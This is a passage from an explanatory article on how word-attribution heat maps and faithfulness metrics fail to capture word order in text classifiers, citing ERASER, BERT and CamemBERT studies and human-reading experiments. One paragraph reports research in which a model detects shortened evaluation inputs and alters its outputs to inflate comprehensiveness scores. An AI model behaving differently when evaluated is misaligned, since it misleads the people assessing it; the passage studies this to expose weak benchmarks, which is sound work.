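The ELI5 tutorial warns of this kind of failure. In one example, the label depends partly on whether the text has an odd number of characters. Agreement falls to 0.79 and the KL divergence rises to 0.33, so the problem is visible, and adding a feature for odd length fixes it. In another example, the classifier uses groups of four or five characters, but the samples are made by deleting whole words. The explanation is misleading, yet agreement is 0.92 and the KL divergence is again 0.020. The tutorial notes that scores can be high simply because the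 samples aren't diverse enough.

Samples made by deleting words vary in length, so they contain enough information to learn a rule about length. But they may not contain enough to learn a rule about word order, because the remaining words are never put in a new order.

### Why faithfulness scores can miss order

Researchers often judge word scores by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two measures from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models. Let m(x) be the probability of the predicted class for text x, and let r be the words with the highest scores. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) gives these formulas:

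comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should lower the probability. Sufficiency should be low, because keeping only those words should barely lower it.

To apply this to classifier A, we can treat an output of +1 as a 100% probability of "original", 0 as 50% and −1 as 0%. Suppose an explanation of "dogs chase cats" highlights "dogs" and "chase". Removing them leaves "cats" and a probability of 50%, so comprehensiveness is 0.5. Keeping only these two words leaves the probability at 100%, so sufficiency is 0. No explanation could score better, because the probability never falls below 50% for any shortened version. Yet the highlights don't show that order matters, and they get the same scores for classifier B.

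A reader could see the difference by reversing the kept words, which takes one more run of the model. "Chase dogs" has a probability of 0% for A and 100% for B, so sufficiency rises to 1 for A but stays at 0 for B.

A low comprehensiveness score can be just as uninformative. In the earlier calculation for the seven-word sentence about Germany, each of the six neighboring pairs gave odds of 4 to 1. Removing any three words leaves three pairs and a probability of 98.5%, compared with 99.98% for the full sentence. Comprehensiveness is therefore only 1.5 percentage points for every choice of three words, including a random one. The score is low because the sentence is redundant, and it can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

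*ERASER* describes these metrics as a starting point and leaves the measurement of faithfulness to further research. Ju and colleagues argue that such tests only compare one attribution method with another. If a test deletes a single word and records the change in probability, it computes the leave-one-out score. A method that agrees with the test is similar to leave-one-out but may not be faithful.

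They demonstrated this with a BERT classifier of film-review excerpts and three attribution methods. Besides leave-one-out, they tested Marg, which replaces words with alternatives that BERT considers likely, and HEDGE, which scores groups of words by replacing the rest of the sentence with padding, a meaningless filler token. The table shows how much the predicted probability fell when the researchers changed words according to each method's scores, with higher numbers counting as better:

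| Method | Test deletes words | Test replaces words | Test uses padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method wins the test that most resembles it, just as the test that moved tokens favored *OrdShap*.

Deletion scores can also be manipulated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) added a procedure that detects which kind of shortened text a model has received and changes the output to suit it. On one dataset, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.2. A model can therefore behave very differently on shortened texts than its behavior on full texts would suggest.

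More recent tests can have the same problem. In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognize sentences that contain "apple" or "banana". They measured faithfulness by multiplying each word's score by the change in output when that word alone is altered or masked. Masking any single word in "dogs chase cats" doesn't change A's output, so every explanation gets a faithfulness of 0, whether or not it mentions order.

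### Does the model use order or just react to strange text?

A reordered sentence is often unlike anything in the training data. If a film-review classifier changes its label after a shuffle, it may have relied on the order of "not" and "good", or it may respond unpredictably to nonsense. In both cases the output depends on order, so a bag-of-words description is incomplete. But the model has a rule about order worth explaining only in the first case.

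The direction of the change can help show whether the model uses word order. Swapping the two cars should move the blame from one driver to the other. If random shuffles, reversals and misspellings all push the model toward the same label, it is more likely to be reacting to damaged text in general. Comparing several natural swaps also helps. If the model tracks who hit whom, its answer should change when the cars trade places, but not when "yesterday" moves from the end of the sentence to the beginning.

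Even a classifier trained on reversed sentences may respond to any disrupted word order rather than specifically to reversal, as Gupta and colleagues' detector seemed to do.

Deleting words also produces unnatural text. The ELI5 tutorial prints a sample from the kidney-stone message that begins "As my kidney, isn' any can". This is hardly more natural than a shuffled sentence, and thousands of such fragments determine the word scores. Natural swaps are better evidence than shuffling or deletion, but someone has to find them, and many texts don't have an obvious one.

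### What people see in a heat map

These checks are of little use if the people who rely on heat maps don't know what the colors leave out. Bogaert and Standaert make a common belief about such readers explicit. Their "word-level univariate first-order plausibility assumption" is that people can understand an explanation only under these conditions:

- It scores single words instead of pairs or larger groups (word-level).
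- It gives each word one number (univariate).
- If several equally good models give different explanations, it shows only the average (first-order).

Under this assumption, an explanation can show the effect of word order only by attaching it to individual words. Bogaert and Standaert adopt the assumption provisionally and call for research into whether people can understand more. They suggest, among other things, scoring ordered groups of words, which could express "dogs before cats". The number of scores would grow quickly with the length of the text. A seven-word sentence has 42 ordered pairs, and a 400-word article has 159,600.

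They also measured how much information ordinary word scores carry under this assumption. As in the study by Loncour and colleagues, they used relevance propagation to explain 100 equally accurate models that differed only in their random seeds, here for 20 articles. They defined signal and noise as follows:

signal = variance across words of each word's average score

noise = average across words of the variance between models

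The ratio of signal to noise was about 0.25, so a typical word's score varied more between models than the average scores varied between words. Bringing the noise below the signal would require averaging the explanations of more than four models. The logistic regression had a stronger signal and no noise, because its training always led to the same solution.

This kind of signal is stronger when the scores of the words differ more, whether or not those differences are faithful to the model. If all the words get the same Shapley value, as in the sentence about Germany, the signal is zero and a heat map would be a single color. A method that always highlighted the first word would have a strong signal and no noise.

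In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) compared such model explanations with the choices of human readers. They asked 26 journalism students and 16 other people to classify ten short excerpts from French-language news and opinion articles and to highlight, in three colors, the words behind their decisions. They then explained the predictions of 100 CamemBERT models for the same excerpts.

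People highlighted fewer, longer stretches of text, while the models' scores were scattered over many words. People agreed with each other more than the models did about the single most important word, but the models often agreed more across all words. People were somewhat more consistent on opinion texts, and the models on news. In one opinion piece, people tended to highlight judgmental verbs such as "gausser" (mock), whereas the models gave more weight to connecting words such as "toutefois" (however) and to the beginnings and ends of sentences.

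Another excerpt ended with three sentences that each began "Et oui" ("And yes"). Readers highlighted the phrase almost every time. Its effect probably comes from the repetition and its place at the start of the sentences, but highlighting can mark only the words. Readers' highlights can therefore miss word order for the same reason that a model's word scores can.

The researchers also sorted the models' scores into the same color levels that people had used, with the same number of words in each. The maps then resembled the human ones more closely, but Bogaert and colleagues caution that part of the measured improvement may come from the many ties the sorting creates. The sorting makes an explanation more plausible without adding information about the model, and A and B would still have the same map.

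People also misread the colors themselves. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences with randomly colored words. The participants rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. Darker colors led to higher ratings, as they should, but people also rated short words lower and words with strong positive or negative sentiment higher. Because the colors were random, these tendencies must have come from the readers.

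Replacing the colors with bar charts removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the colors to offset people's predicted errors reduced a drift in the ratings during the experiment. These remedies help people read each score accurately, but each score still applies to only a single word.

Readers may supply the missing relations between words themselves. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked people to rate the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences, such as "York" in "New York". Highlighting on neighboring words changed the ratings. With random scores, a strongly highlighted word on the left could make the next word seem more important if the two formed a phrase, and less important if they didn't. Left and right neighbors had different effects. With real SHAP scores the pattern was different, but neighbors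 still affected the ratings.

Neither study measured what people concluded about word order. But if readers combine neighboring highlights into phrases, someone who sees "not" and "good" highlighted may assume that the model processed "not good" as a unit. The same highlights could come from a model that ignores word order. Printing the result of a swap under the heat map, such as "exchanging the two cars changes the prediction", would show readers an effect of word order that the colors can't show.
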